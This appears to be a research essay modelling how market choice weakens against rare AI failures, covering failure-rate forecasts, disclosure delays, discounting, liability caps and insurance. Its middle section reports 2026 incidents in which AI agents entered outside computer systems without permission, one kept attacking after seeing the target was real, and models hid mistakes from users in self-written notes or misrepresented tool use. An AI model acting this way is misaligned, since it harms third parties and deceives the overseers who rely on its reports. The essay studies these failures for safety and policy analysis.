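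The market model uses expected failures, which depend on the sum of the elicitation probabilities over all queries rather than on the worst query's probability alone. Jones and colleagues found that the chance of at least one failure can be high even when no single query is especially risky. Their forecasts of that chance from 1,000 queries had an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 20. An error of that size in fq would change the earlier worked value of s from 0.036 to 0.0018 or 0.72. A developer can use such a forecast to anticipate failures, but often can't use it to determine whether s exceeds an everyday advantage of 0.02.

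The method also assumes that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when the two differ, and their simulated deployments were at most a thousand times larger than the test sets.

Even when the two sets come from the same distribution, the smaller one may not include the situation that matters. Suppose a typical user sends 3,000 messages a year, as all the calculations below assume. If the situation arises once a decade for each user and takes one message, it makes up one in 30,000 messages. A random test set of 900 messages has a 3% chance of including it, while a deployment of 90,000 would include about three cases. Without an example in the test set, the forecast works only if the system's answers to ordinary messages show how it would behave in the rare situation.

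Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, show that this gap biases the forecast downwards. They tested this on real user prompts marked as toxic, using the probability that a model's answer begins with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one of the worse cases, chosen as an illustration, a random set of 250 prompts gave a forecast about 60 times too low for another 2,050 prompts from the same collection. They propose training models to make their rare failures easier to forecast, which greatly reduced the error in two artificial settings.

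Evaluators should judge a test set by how many times it contains the relevant situation. A million messages from ordinary days may show precisely how a system behaves on those days but provide almost no information about how it behaves in a crisis.

### Reading failure rates from real conversations

Developers can also look for failures in recorded conversations, which contain situations in roughly the proportions that users meet them. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took conversations between users and earlier OpenAI models, removed the last answer and had a new model write another. A separate model then graded the new answers for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The result is a failure rate per message, which combines how often a situation arises with how often the system fails in it. Multiplying this rate by the number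 of messages a user sends in a year gives fq.

Williams and colleagues calculated that a sample of about 700,000 answers would let them detect any new kind of misbehaviour that occurred in more than about 0.003% of answers, or one in 35,000. At 3,000 messages a year, that is one failure in about twelve years, so a failure that each user sees once a decade is just frequent enough to detect. If the situation arises once a decade but q is 0.2, the failure occurs once in 50 years, or once in 150,000 messages. That is too rare to detect as a new kind of misbehaviour, but still more frequent than one in 200,000 messages, which OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives as the limit for measuring a behaviour's frequency.

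The typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, but a few errors were much larger. Williams and colleagues predicted that GPT-5.4 would use its browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search in 1.7 of every 100,000 answers. The actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast, mainly because the simulation did not match real use closely enough.

A rate measured for one version may not hold for the next. Hateful content appeared in 11.4 of every 100,000 answers from GPT-5, 38.0 from GPT-5.1, 17.8 from GPT-5.2 and 39.0 from GPT-5.4. Rates also varied considerably while a single version was in use, although Williams and colleagues note that changes to its instructions may explain some of this. An estimate of fq therefore needs to be updated regularly, even if the disposition persists.

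Recorded conversations are little help with worldwide crises, because if no crisis occurred while developers were collecting them, replaying more of them will not add one. Large samples can also miss very rare failures. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations. A simulation of one million conversations has a 9.5% chance of including it, the same as the chance that a once-a-decade crisis occurs in a given year.

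Access to the best pooled evidence is also uneven. OpenAI acknowledges on its alignment blog that often only developers have the most informative data on how their models behave in use. A developer deciding what to release may have a fair estimate of fq while its customers have almost none. Outsiders can make rougher estimates from public data. When Williams and colleagues replayed WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, their estimates were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for recent private data.

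### When events come in clusters

Many situations strike a whole region or industry, rather than separate users or the whole world. The rule of three still applies to these, but n has to be the number of independent chances for the event to happen. Suppose that each event reaches all 50,000 users in one of 200 regions, and that events in different regions are independent. If every event would have caused at least one failure that someone noticed, a year without any failure gives the following upper bounds on the yearly failure rate.

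| How the situation strikes | Independent chances in a year | Upper bound per year |
|---|---|---|
| Each user separately | 10 million | 0.0000003 |
| 50,000 users at a time | 200 | 0.015 |
| All ten million users at once | 1 | 3 |

Treating the worldwide event as ten million independent trials would give a bound ten million times too tight. Clustering does not change the average number of failures per user, so a long enough record would still give the right value of fq, but people would be too confident in an estimate from a short record.

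Forecasts for language models can contain the same mistake. To predict the highest risk among n new queries, Angell and colleagues take the probability that a single query's risk stays below a threshold and raise it to the power n, which is correct if the queries are independent. They tested this on 7,725 rewordings of 309 requests, split at random into one set for estimation and one for checking. With 25 rewordings of each request, nearly every request must have had versions in both sets. The forecast's success is therefore stronger evidence that the method works for new wordings of familiar requests than that it works for new situations. In a crisis, millions of people might send nearly the same request within hours, and the effective n would be far smaller than the number of messages.

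## Estimating the delay before a failure is known, and the discount

Three things must happen before a failure can count against an AI system. Someone has to notice it (detection), connect it to a particular system (attribution) and tell the people who choose between systems (disclosure). The revelation delay T ends when all three are done. The steps can overlap or come in a different order, so adding up a typical time for each may overstate T.

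In 2026 AI agents repeatedly entered computer systems without permission, and the published timelines are detailed enough to show where the time went.

### Incidents in 2026

Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, quickly detected an attack by OpenAI's models, but identifying the attacker took longer. The attack began on 11 July, and Hugging Face ended it two days after detecting it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

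*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) lists what came next. OpenAI asked Hugging Face whether it was among those affected. On 19 July OpenAI found an attack on one of its own internal systems, and the next day it asked Hugging Face to help cancel login credentials uncovered during the investigation. Hugging Face had already cancelled them, and OpenAI realized only then that the two incidents were the same. OpenAI (2026) published a statement on 21 July.

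In Australia, detection and disclosure accounted for most of the delay. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) draws on emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament. On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance system. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after searching back through billions of test and training runs. It emailed the agency responsible on 10 September, at an address for public tips, and nobody read the message for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office heard nine days after the email, and the public heard on 24 September. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complaining about the delay.

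Anthropic and Google both had incidents in security tests that involved the outside firm Irregular. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), its models gained access to the systems of three organizations, in the earliest cases in April. Anthropic started looking for such incidents on 23 July and had found all three by the next day. It notified the organizations on 27 July and the public on 30 July. According to News' *Google confirms AI model breached 3 real firms during May security test* (2026), Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May. Irregular told Google at the end of July, but Google confirmed the incident only on 18 September, after a newspaper asked about it. Sabin (2026) points out in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that Google had until then been one of the few AI labs without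 a disclosed security lapse.

On 16 September OpenAI also published six reports of unexpected model behaviour, along with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI care au ridicat riscuri* gives exact dates for two of the cases. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* describes an older one, from October 2025.

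| Incident | Who was harmed | Happened | Developer knew | Public knew | Total delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face intrusion | Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 21 July | 10 days | Willison; The Record |
| Medicare portal | An Australian government agency | 19 June | By 12 August | 24 September | 97 days | Information Age; Cyprus Mail |
| Anthropic's tests | Three organizations | From April | 24 July | 30 July | 91–120 days for the earliest | Anthropic |
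| Gemini test | Three companies | May | End of July | 18 September | 110–140 days | A News |
| Unauthorized use of an exposed access key | The key's owner | 15 May | 25 May | 16 September | 124 days | Mediafax |
| Stray instructions in a model's work summaries | No outsider reported | 18 July | 9 August | 16 September | 60 days | Mediafax |
| File put online so that an answer could cite it | No outsider reported | October 2025 | Unclear | 16 September | 320–350 days | The Indian Express |

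The seven delays average about four months. The time between the developer discovering a failure and the public learning of it ranges from one day for Hugging Face to 114 days for the access key. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* lists another case, in which models wrote themselves notes to hide mistakes from users. OpenAI discovered it on 9 July and published it 69 days later.

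T therefore depends on who is choosing. In the case of the access key, T was ten days for the developer deciding what to release, because it could act on its own discovery, and 124 days for its customers. A law that forced prompt disclosure would shorten only the customers' delay, while better monitoring would shorten both.

People can know which company's system was involved and still disagree about whether a disposition caused the failure. Anthropic considers its incidents closer to a failure of the test set-up than of the models, because its prompts told the models they had no internet access when they did. Google's spokesperson said that Gemini "acted appropriately", since it stopped each time it realized that the systems were real. Jack Cable, who runs a security start-up, disagreed, saying that models were exceeding their limits and carrying out real attacks. A chooser who accepts a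 company's explanation may never attribute the failure to the disposition, in which case the failure doesn't count against it.

### Failures in testing

Nearly all these failures happened while developers were training or testing models, so the dates are an uncertain guide to how long a failure in ordinary use would stay hidden. They measure how quickly somebody discovered a failure, but they don't show whether any customer left as a result.

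Testing makes some failures easier to find because developers can keep full transcripts. Once Anthropic decided to look, it found three incidents among 141,006 test runs in about a day. A firm that uses an AI system on confidential records may not let the developer see them. But in ordinary use the injured party is often the user, who may notice at once that records are missing, whereas the outsiders harmed in the tests had no reason to be watching. Hugging Face detected its intruders, but the Australian government did not, and neither did the two organizations Anthropic could reach at first.

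The delay also depends on how hard developers look for failures. After the Medicare incident, OpenAI began to monitor models in real time during tests, with alarms for unauthorized internet activity. It then alerted the government of New South Wales to another intrusion within 48 hours, according to The News International's *OpenAI admits ‘not good enough’ response to Australia government hacks*. By comparison, 83 days passed between the Medicare incident and OpenAI's email. However, the alarm covers a behaviour that OpenAI already knew to watch for. A disposition that nobody has thought of may not set off an alarm, so the older delays are probably a better guide for such failures.

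### Why the observed delays are too short

A list of incidents can include only failures that someone has already found. A list compiled in 2026 omits recent failures that will take five years to surface, so its average delay is too short. Statisticians call this truncation bias.

The severity of the bias depends on how far back the search goes. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI was reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025, about 11 months before the hearing in October. No failure from that period could have shown a longer delay by then. The table below shows what an investigator would see at the end of such a period if failures happened at a steady rate and each hidden failure had the same chance of surfacing in every month.

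| True average delay | Share of failures already found | Average delay among those found |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 73% | 2.0 months |
| 1 year | 35% | 3.1 months |
| 3 years | 14% | 3.5 months |
| 10 years | 4% | 3.6 months |

The last column hardly changes when the true average rises from one year to ten. A failure from the start of the period can have an observed delay of up to 11 months, but one from last month can have only a short one. When failures surface slowly, the average delay among those found approaches one-third of the period, whatever the true average is. The 2026 incidents come from several searches and don't fit this calculation exactly. Still, an observed average of about four months is not far from what we would expect even if most failures took years to surface, so it barely limits how large T could be.

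The timing of the searches makes the problem worse. Anthropic began its review because OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI found the Medicare incident in a review that followed the same attack. Several of the delays ended together because Hugging Face caught its intruders in July. If it had missed them, incidents from April and June might have stayed hidden much longer.

Some known failures may never become public. CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* describes a Reuters report that OpenAI's agents had taken over a dormant German wiki in the spring, and that OpenAI officials knew but chose not to disclose it. OpenAI later said that the activity was not a security incident. Google likewise thought that its incident did not warrant public disclosure. OpenAI also said that its six reports were an initial set and did not cover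 every known case. A failure that never becomes public doesn't affect choosers who react to public news, so if half of all failures stay secret, s is half of what the formula gives for the rest.

For this reason, an estimate of s should average the weights of failures, not their delays. Suppose that half of all failures surface after three months and half after ten years, and that ρ + h is 0.4 per year. The half that surfaces quickly keeps 90% of its weight and the other half keeps 2%, so the average weight is 46%, and the quickly discovered failures provide nearly all of the selection. Putting the average delay of just over five years into the formula would instead give a weight of 13%.

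### Safety problems in approved drugs

The remedy for truncation is to choose a group of products in advance and follow it for many years, as medical researchers have done with drugs. In *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017) followed the 222 new drugs and biological treatments that the US Food and Drug Administration approved between 2001 and 2010, for a median of 11.7 years. For 71 of them, the regulator withdrew the product, gave it the strongest kind of warning label or issued a public safety notice about it. Three-quarters of the first such events came more than two and a half years after approval, half came after more than 4.2 years, and a quarter came after more than six. A study that stopped after 11 months would therefore have missed nearly all of them.

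The study's 4.2 years start at a drug's approval, however, while T starts at the failure. They include the time before enough patients had taken the drug and been harmed, which should be counted in the trigger frequency, not in T. Drug regulators also often need many cases to tell a side effect from an illness that patients would have had anyway, whereas the record of an AI agent's actions may show directly what it did. The 4.2 years are therefore best treated as a cautious value of T for AI failures that are hard to tell from ordinary bad luck, such as slightly worse advice.

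Severe harms may be discovered sooner than milder ones. *Timing of New Black Box Warnings and Withdrawals for Prescription Medications* (Lasser, Allen and colleagues, 2002) covers 548 drugs approved between 1975 and 1999. Half of the withdrawals came within two years of a drug's introduction, while half of all serious actions, which also included new warnings, came within seven. If AI failures follow the same pattern, T is shorter when the loss L is large, and selection against the worst failures is stronger than a single average delay implies. The analogy is limited because a drug's harm also becomes apparent sooner if it is common or unusual.

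### The discount rate

For firms that foresee a loss, the required return on investment is the natural measure of ρ, because money spent now to avoid a later loss could be invested elsewhere. *Why Do Firms Use High Discount Rates?* (Jagannathan, Matsa and colleagues, 2016) surveyed firms in the United States and found that they typically required about 15% a year, nearly twice their cost of capital. *Corporate Discount Rates* (Gormsen and Huber, 2025) collected the required returns that firms mentioned in calls with investors and found that firms had not lowered them in line with the cost of capital, so the gap had widened. A return of 15% a year corresponds to a continuous rate of ln 1.15, or about 0.14.

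These returns apply to investment projects, and a firm may discount the loss of its own records differently. Managers require 15% partly because they have limited time and prefer the best projects, which has little to do with how much they would pay to prevent a disaster. A value near 0.14 is reasonable for firms, but there is no strong reason to insist on it for individual users.

For choosers who react to public failures, ρ is the growth rate of the number of users. ChatGPT grew from over 800 million weekly users in October 2025 to 1.2 billion in September 2026. The logarithm of the ratio is 0.41, and dividing by 11 months gives 0.44 per year. The true rate is slightly lower because the first figure was a minimum, so ρ is about 0.4 for this market. A failure from October 2025 that became public in September 2026, like the file in the table of incidents, would keep about two-thirds of its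 weight.

This growth rate cannot continue over the longer delays. At 0.4 per year, ChatGPT would have 8.9 billion weekly users after five more years, more than the world's population. For a delay of several years, it is better to use the actual ratio of past to present users. Weekly users may also be the wrong measure. If the dangerous situation arises only when an agent controls other software, the relevant growth is in that kind of use, which can grow much faster or slower than weekly users.

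Choosers who know the failure rate at the time can avoid the growth discount, but OpenAI's reports describe individual cases and give few rates. Most outsiders can see only a list of incidents, so they are likely to give too little weight to failures from when the service was smaller.

### The replacement rate

If a new version takes over n times a year and each replacement breaks the link to blame with probability c, then the replacement rate h is about nc. Release dates can provide n, while c depends on how people assign blame.

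A version can remain in service long after it stops being its developer's leading model. Claude 3 Opus was Anthropic's leading model for less than four months, from March 2024 until Claude 3.5 Sonnet overtook it in June, but it remained available to developers until January 2026, 22 months after its release. GPT-4, counting its Turbo version, was OpenAI's leading model for 14 months, from March 2023 until GPT-4o arrived in May 2024, and it stayed in ChatGPT until April 2025, 25 months after its release.

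Which of these periods matters depends on who is choosing the model. Users who always take the newest model change versions as often as the leader does, about one to three times a year in these two examples. A firm that has built a product around one version may keep it until the developer withdraws it, in which case n is about 0.5. An old version's record also stays relevant to that firm for longer, because the firm is still using that version when the failures surface.

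The incidents suggest that c is small. The agent that entered the Medicare portal was internal, and no customer could have chosen it, yet people still blamed OpenAI. Albanese raised the matter with OpenAI's chief executive, and on 6 October its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologized to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney. Headlines mostly named the company rather than the model. If customers also blame the company rather than the version, h is close to zero, at least over the few months covered by these incidents.

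Companies also give customers reasons to treat versions differently. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.7 continued its attack after recognizing that the target was real, whereas the company's latest model stopped. Anthropic warned that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison, but a customer might still conclude that the fault is gone and stop counting the earlier failures against the successor. This raises h if the successor still has the disposition.

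A disposition can persist in a lineage, meaning the successive versions and running copies of one model family, but become less frequent. Mediafax reports that OpenAI found notes for hiding mistakes or misbehaviour in 2.15% of the monitored summaries from the training of GPT-5.6 Sol and in 0.27% of those from the training of GPT-6 Astra, about an eighth of the earlier rate. It is better to lower the failure probability q for the new version and let the old record keep the rest of its weight than to count such a drop as a complete break in h.

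If one replacement in ten breaks the link, h is 0.3 for users who follow a leader that changes three times a year and 0.05 for firms that keep each version for two years. In the faster case, h would reach 1 only if a third of replacements broke the link. That seems high for a well-known company selling under its own name. It is more plausible when another business offers the model under its own brand, because that business can change suppliers without its users ever learning which lineage they are using.

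### How much the delay matters

The table below gives the remaining weight, exp(−(ρ + h)T), with ρ set at 0.2 per year. This rate is between the estimates for firms that foresee a loss and for users who react to public failures.

| Delay T | h = 0 | h = 0.3 | h = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 99% | 99% | 97% |
| 3 months | 95% | 88% | 74% |
| 1 year | 82% | 61% | 30% |
| 3 years | 55% | 22% | 2.7% |

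If failures surface within a few months, as most of the listed ones did, even a high replacement rate removes only about a quarter of the weight, and the other factors in the formula are far more uncertain than the discount. If the delay is three years, raising h from 0 to 1 weakens selection twentyfold. The uncertainty about ρ matters less. With h at 0, the same delay leaves 66% of the weight if ρ is 0.14 and 30% if ρ is 0.4.

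In the earlier example, the chooser's yearly loss before any discount, fqkL, was 0.06, and the risky system's everyday advantage was 0.02, so the safe system gains market share as long as more than a third of the loss's weight remains after the discount. For this to hold with ρ at 0.2 and h at zero, failures can take up to five and a half years to surface. The limit falls to 2.2 years with h at 0.3 and to 11 months with h at 1, which is about as long as OpenAI's uploaded file from October 2025 took to become public.

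## Estimating how much of the loss the chooser bears

Even a failure discovered immediately affects the choice of system only to the extent that it hurts the chooser. We can't estimate the loss L or the chooser's share k until we identify the chooser, because an employee, the firm that bought the system and the developer that released it lose different amounts from the same event.

### One failure, three choosers

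Suppose an employee of an accounting firm asks the risky file manager to tidy a folder, and it permanently destroys client records. The total harm is 100 units of money. The clients, who had no say in the choice of software, lose 60. The firm loses 30 in repairs and lost business, the developer loses 8 in compensation and other costs, and the employee loses 2 in unpaid overtime.

The firm's k is therefore 0.30, the developer's 0.08 and the employee's 0.02. L also depends on the chooser because it is measured in years of the service's value to that chooser. The yearly values below are assumptions. The developer's value is its profit on the subscription, and the employee's is the effort saved.

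| Chooser | Own loss | k | Service's yearly value to the chooser | L (years) | kL (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm | 30 | 0.30 | 10 | 10 | 3 |
| Developer | 8 | 0.08 | 4 | 25 | 2 |
| Employee | 2 | 0.02 | 2 | 50 | 1 |

The employee's k is a fifteenth of the firm's, but the employee's kL is a third of the firm's because the employee also gains less from the service. Combining one chooser's k with another's L would give a meaningless result.

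The same failure can lead two choosers to opposite decisions. If each user has 0.02 failures a year and they are discovered immediately, s is 0.06 for the firm and 0.02 for the employee. If the risky system's everyday advantage, b, is 0.02 for the firm, the firm prefers the safe system. But b may be higher for the employee, who has to answer the safe system's questions. If b is 0.05 for the employee, an employee who is free to choose the tool picks the risky one.

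The formula uses only the product kL, which is often easier to estimate directly, by dividing the chooser's own loss by the yearly value of the service. That value is the most the chooser would pay per year to keep the service, which is usually more than the fee. If a failure costs a firm $60,000 and the firm pays $6,000 a year but would pay up to $20,000, kL is 3. Dividing by the fee would wrongly give 10. Estimating k separately is still useful because contracts and laws mostly change who bears a loss, not how large it is.

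### External costs

Economists call a harm external when it falls on people who have no part in the decision that causes it. The clients' 60 units of loss are external to all three choosers, as was the damage to organizations whose systems AI agents entered in 2026. Even if the employee, the firm and the developer decided together and fully counted each other's losses, k would be only 0.4.

Harm that falls on users can be external too. Suppose ten million people all use the risky system, and each has 0.02 failures a year. Each failure does harm worth five years of service, spread evenly over all users of AI services, perhaps through higher bank charges. Every user then loses 0.1 a year, five times the everyday advantage of 0.02. But a user who switches to the safe system avoids only a ten-millionth of that 0.1 and gives up the 0.02. No user therefore gains by switching alone, even though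 each would gain 0.08 a year if everyone switched.

The replicator equation gives the same answer. A harm that users of both systems bear equally lowers the value of both by the same amount, so it cancels out of the difference between them. A shared benefit also cancels. If the safe system's caution makes online records more reliable for everybody, users of the risky system benefit too.

A shared harm counts if only one system's users share it. If banks charged extra only to customers who used the risky system, those customers could avoid the charge by switching.

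### Can severity make up for rarity?

Rare failures may also be the most harmful. Since s depends on f multiplied by L, a situation that arises a tenth as often produces the same selection if its failures do ten times the harm. Market choice might then select against rare disasters as strongly as against frequent minor failures.

This works only while the chooser's own loss grows in step with the total harm, and nobody can lose more than they have. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyzes how this limit affects people who may have to pay for accidents. A party is judgment proof if it can't pay in full what a court finds it liable for. Someone with assets of $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000, so their incentive to prevent the accident is too weak.

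The strength of this effect depends on the legal rule. Suppose a precaution costs effort worth $2,000 and halves a 10% chance of doing $100,000 of harm. It prevents $5,000 of expected harm, so it is worth taking. Under strict liability, where injurers pay for any accident they cause, the precaution saves someone with $30,000 only 5% of that sum, or $1,500, so they don't take it. Under a negligence rule, where careful people pay nothing, it saves them the full 10%, or $3,000, so they do. In this example, people take the precaution under strict liability only if they have more than $40,000, but under negligence they take it if they have more than $20,000. Shavell found the same general pattern. His model treats care as effort rather than spending, and *On the Judgment Proof Problem* (MacMinn, 2002) re-examines the comparison between the rules with that assumption in mind.

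Choosing the safe system is a precaution of this kind, and the chooser gives up an everyday advantage to take it. Let A be the most a chooser can lose, in years of the service's value. If kL would exceed A, the chooser loses only A, so k falls to A/L. The table shows a firm that bears 30% of the harm, up to a maximum loss of 30 years. One column holds the failure rate fq at 0.001 per year. In the last column, fq starts at 0.01 and falls tenfold for each tenfold rise in harm. Neither column includes any delay.

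| Total harm L (years) | Firm's loss (years) | k | s with fq fixed | s with fq falling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.003 | 0.03 |
| 100 | 30 | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 1,000 | 30 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.003 |
| 10,000 | 30 | 0.003 | 0.03 | 0.0003 |

Greater severity offsets rarity in exact proportion until the firm's loss reaches its ceiling, A. Beyond that, greater severity doesn't add to the firm's loss. The firm therefore has a reason to avoid the risky system only if the failure rate, fq, exceeds b/A, where b is the everyday advantage. If b is 0.02 and A is 30, this threshold is one failure in 1,500 years of use, however severe the failure. A delay raises the threshold.

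The ceiling varies widely between choosers. A firm with $20 million in assets that gets $200,000 a year of value from the service has a ceiling of 100 years. So does a person who owns $50,000 and values the service at $500 a year. But if the failure could kill that person, and they value their own life at $10 million, the ceiling is 20,000 years, and they have reason to switch even if fq is only just above one in a million. The severity argument therefore still largely holds when the harm is physical harm to the chooser. It is weakest when a failure ruins many other people, because the chooser's loss stops rising long before the total does. A developer's loss reaches its ceiling no later than the point at which a failure destroys its whole business.

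Choosers may also fear ruin more than the money lost would suggest. If a firm counts bankruptcy as three times as bad as the sum it would lose, s is three times as high once the firm has reached its ceiling. But s still doesn't increase as the harm to others grows.

When failures differ in size, we should apply the ceiling to each failure before taking the average. Suppose that 99 failures in 100 each do harm worth one year of service and the other does harm worth 1,000 years. With k at 0.3 and the firm's loss from the large failure capped at 30 years, the firm loses an average of 0.6 years per failure. Multiplying k by the average L, which is about 11, would give 3.3 years and overstate selection more than fivefold.

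### What providers' contracts do

AI providers usually limit what they owe their customers to one year's fees. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* limit each side's liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and exclude indirect losses such as lost profits or lost data. For individuals, OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) set the limit at the greater of 12 months' payments or $100, and also exclude lost data. Someone who pays $20 a month could recover at most $240, and might recover nothing if an assistant destroyed their records. Both companies apply these limits only as far as the law allows.

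Customers rarely pay more for a service than it is worth to them, so a year's fees normally don't exceed the value of a year's service. If a customer loses 30 years of that value in a failure, and the provider's liability is limited to one year's fees, the customer bears at least 29 years of the loss.

Such a limit lowers the developer's k but raises the customer's. In the accounting example, suppose 6 of the developer's 8 units were compensation to the firm, and the firm pays fees of 2 units a year. A limit of one year's fees caps the compensation at 2 units, which moves the other 4 units of loss from the developer to the firm. The developer then has less reason to avoid releasing the risky system, and the firm has more reason to avoid buying it.

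Neither company's limit binds outsiders, who never agreed to it. If the clients sue the developer and win 10 units, the developer's share of the loss rises. But the contract may include an indemnity, a promise by one side to cover claims that others bring against the other side. If the firm has agreed to indemnify the developer against the clients' claim, the firm bears the 10 units.

| Arrangement | Clients | Firm | Developer | Employee |
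|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 60 | 30 | 8 | 2 |
| Limit of one year's fees | 60 | 34 | 4 | 2 |
| Same limit, and clients win 10 from the developer | 50 | 34 | 14 | 2 |
| Same, and the firm indemnifies the developer | 50 | 44 | 4 | 2 |

Customer indemnities vary in scope. Anthropic asks business customers to cover claims about the data they put in or about use that breaks its rules, so Anthropic may still bear a claim from an outsider harmed during permitted use. OpenAI's standard business agreement of May 2025 also made customers cover claims related to any application they had built on its models. A version approved for US government buyers in April 2026 kept the liability limit of 12 months' payments, but it dropped the customer's indemnity and exempted injury or death caused by OpenAI's negligence from the limit. A buyer with enough bargaining power can therefore leave more of the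 loss with the developer, which makes the developer more careful but weakens the buyer's selection against risky systems.

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) make users responsible for supervising an AI agent, for the actions it takes on their behalf and for any payments it makes. This raises the user's k, although many users may not have read the terms and so may not foresee the loss.

Claims over copyright and other intellectual property are the main exception. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google Cloud promise, subject to conditions, to cover business customers when a third party brings such a claim over the output. The customer's k for a disposition to reproduce protected text may therefore be close to zero, and most of the selection has to come from developers. These indemnities don't cover a customer's losses when its assistant deletes records or sends money to the wrong account.

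### Insurance and liability law

A law that made the accounting firm liable for its clients' losses would raise its k from 0.30 to 0.90, provided the firm could pay. Liability insurance can preserve the incentive even if the firm couldn't cover the losses itself. An insurer that knew the failure rates of both systems would charge the firm more for using the risky one. With 0.02 failures a year and 60 units of harm to clients, the extra premium is 1.2 units a year, or 12% of what the service is worth to the firm. The firm pays this every year, even if no failure has happened, so the incentive isn't weakened by the ceiling on what the firm can pay or by delays in discovering failures. Shavell gives the example of a chemical plant that could do several million dollars of harm but whose expected losses are only about $100,000, which many more owners could afford.

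This depends on the insurer being able to tell the systems apart. If it charges the same premium for both, the clients' 60 units no longer affect the firm's choice, and k returns to 0.30. If the policy also covers the firm's own losses, k is zero. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) likewise concludes that compulsory insurance tends to improve incentives when insurers can observe how careful their customers are and to weaken them when they can't. For rare AI failures, insurers would need estimates of fq, which are hard to obtain.

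Firms may not buy enough insurance unless the law requires it. Shavell points out that when someone with $30,000 insures against a liability of $100,000, seven-tenths of the premium pays for losses they would never have had to bear. The law can instead require a minimum level of assets. This raises the ceiling A for everyone still in the market, but it shuts out smaller firms that could have paid for the expected harm but not the worst case. The law can also hold an employer liable for harm its employees do, which strengthens selection only if the employer can control which system the employees use.

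None of these remedies helps if nobody finds out who caused the harm. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan note in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures* that legal scholars had used the same terms for injurers who can't pay and injurers who are never caught, and they propose to separate the two. In the market model, inability to pay lowers k, while a failure that nobody traces to the system has an infinite revelation delay T. Lowering k for an untraced failure as well would count the same weakening of selection twice.

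### Noticing a wrong value of k

An estimate of k is probably too high if the people who suffer most of the loss cannot change which system is used. A hospital patient does not choose the software that schedules operations, and a clerk whose files disappear may have to keep using the same assistant because another department signed the contract. Adding their losses to the hospital's or the firm's would overstate the strength of selection.

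One way to check is to list who lost what in a set of past failures and who then decided whether to renew. If the victims complained but the buyer renewed on the same terms, the buyer probably bore little of the loss. The buyer may also have renewed because it had no better alternative, so the check is more informative when a safe system was available at a similar price.

Outsiders can sometimes pass a loss back to the chooser. If the accounting firm has to refund its clients 15 of their 60 units, its k rises from 0.30 to 0.45. If clients take their business elsewhere, the firm's loss rises but theirs does not fall, so L increases too. An estimate made soon after the failure will miss both effects, because refunds and cancelled contracts can take months. An estimate of k may also be too low if customers abandon a system after a failure that did not harm them and that they had no reason to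 expect would happen to them. They may be treating harm to other people as partly their own.

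## Calculating the once-a-decade case and judging whether selection is too weak

Suppose each user faces a dangerous situation once in ten years, and the risky system always fails in it. A failure does harm worth six months of the service, and the chooser bears a fifth of that, or about five weeks. With f = 0.1, q = 1, L = 0.5 and k = 0.2, the chooser loses an average of 0.01 a year, or 1% of the service's yearly value. These inputs and the rates and delays below are illustrative.

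How much of this loss counts depends on how long choosers take to learn of failures. In the fast case, they learn after three months, blame stays attached to the system (h = 0), and later losses are discounted at a rate of 0.2 per year (ρ = 0.2). The selection strength, s, is then 0.01 × exp(−0.2 × 0.25), or about 0.0095 per year. In the slow case, they learn after three years and blame detaches from the system at a rate of about once a year (h = 1), so s is 0.01 × exp(−1.2 × 3), or about 0.00027 per year.

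For comparison, suppose another system fails once every working day, 250 times a year, and each time the chooser loses a quarter of that day's value, or 0.001 of the year's. The chooser notices at once and bears the whole loss, so s is 0.25. Market choice acts about 26 times as strongly on this daily failure as on the once-a-decade failure in the fast case, and about 900 times as strongly as on the once-a-decade failure in the slow case.

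| | Everyday failure | Once a decade, fast case | Once a decade, slow case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures per user per year | 250 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chooser's loss per failure (years of service) | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Yearly loss before any discount | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Weight left after the delay | 100% | 95% | 2.7% |
| Selection strength s, per year | 0.25 | 0.0095 | 0.00027 |
| Years for the risky share to fall from 50% to 1%, with β at 10 | 1.8 | 48 | 1,700 |

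The everyday failure happens 2,500 times as often as the rare one, but the chooser loses a hundredth as much each time, so its yearly loss is 25 times as large. The delay barely increases this ratio in the fast case but multiplies it by 37 in the slow one.

The figures in the table are for failures that lose the chooser weeks of value. The accounting firm in the earlier example lost three years' worth of service in one failure, thirty times the loss assumed here. With that loss, s is 0.29 in the fast case, slightly more than for the everyday failure, and 0.008 in the slow case.

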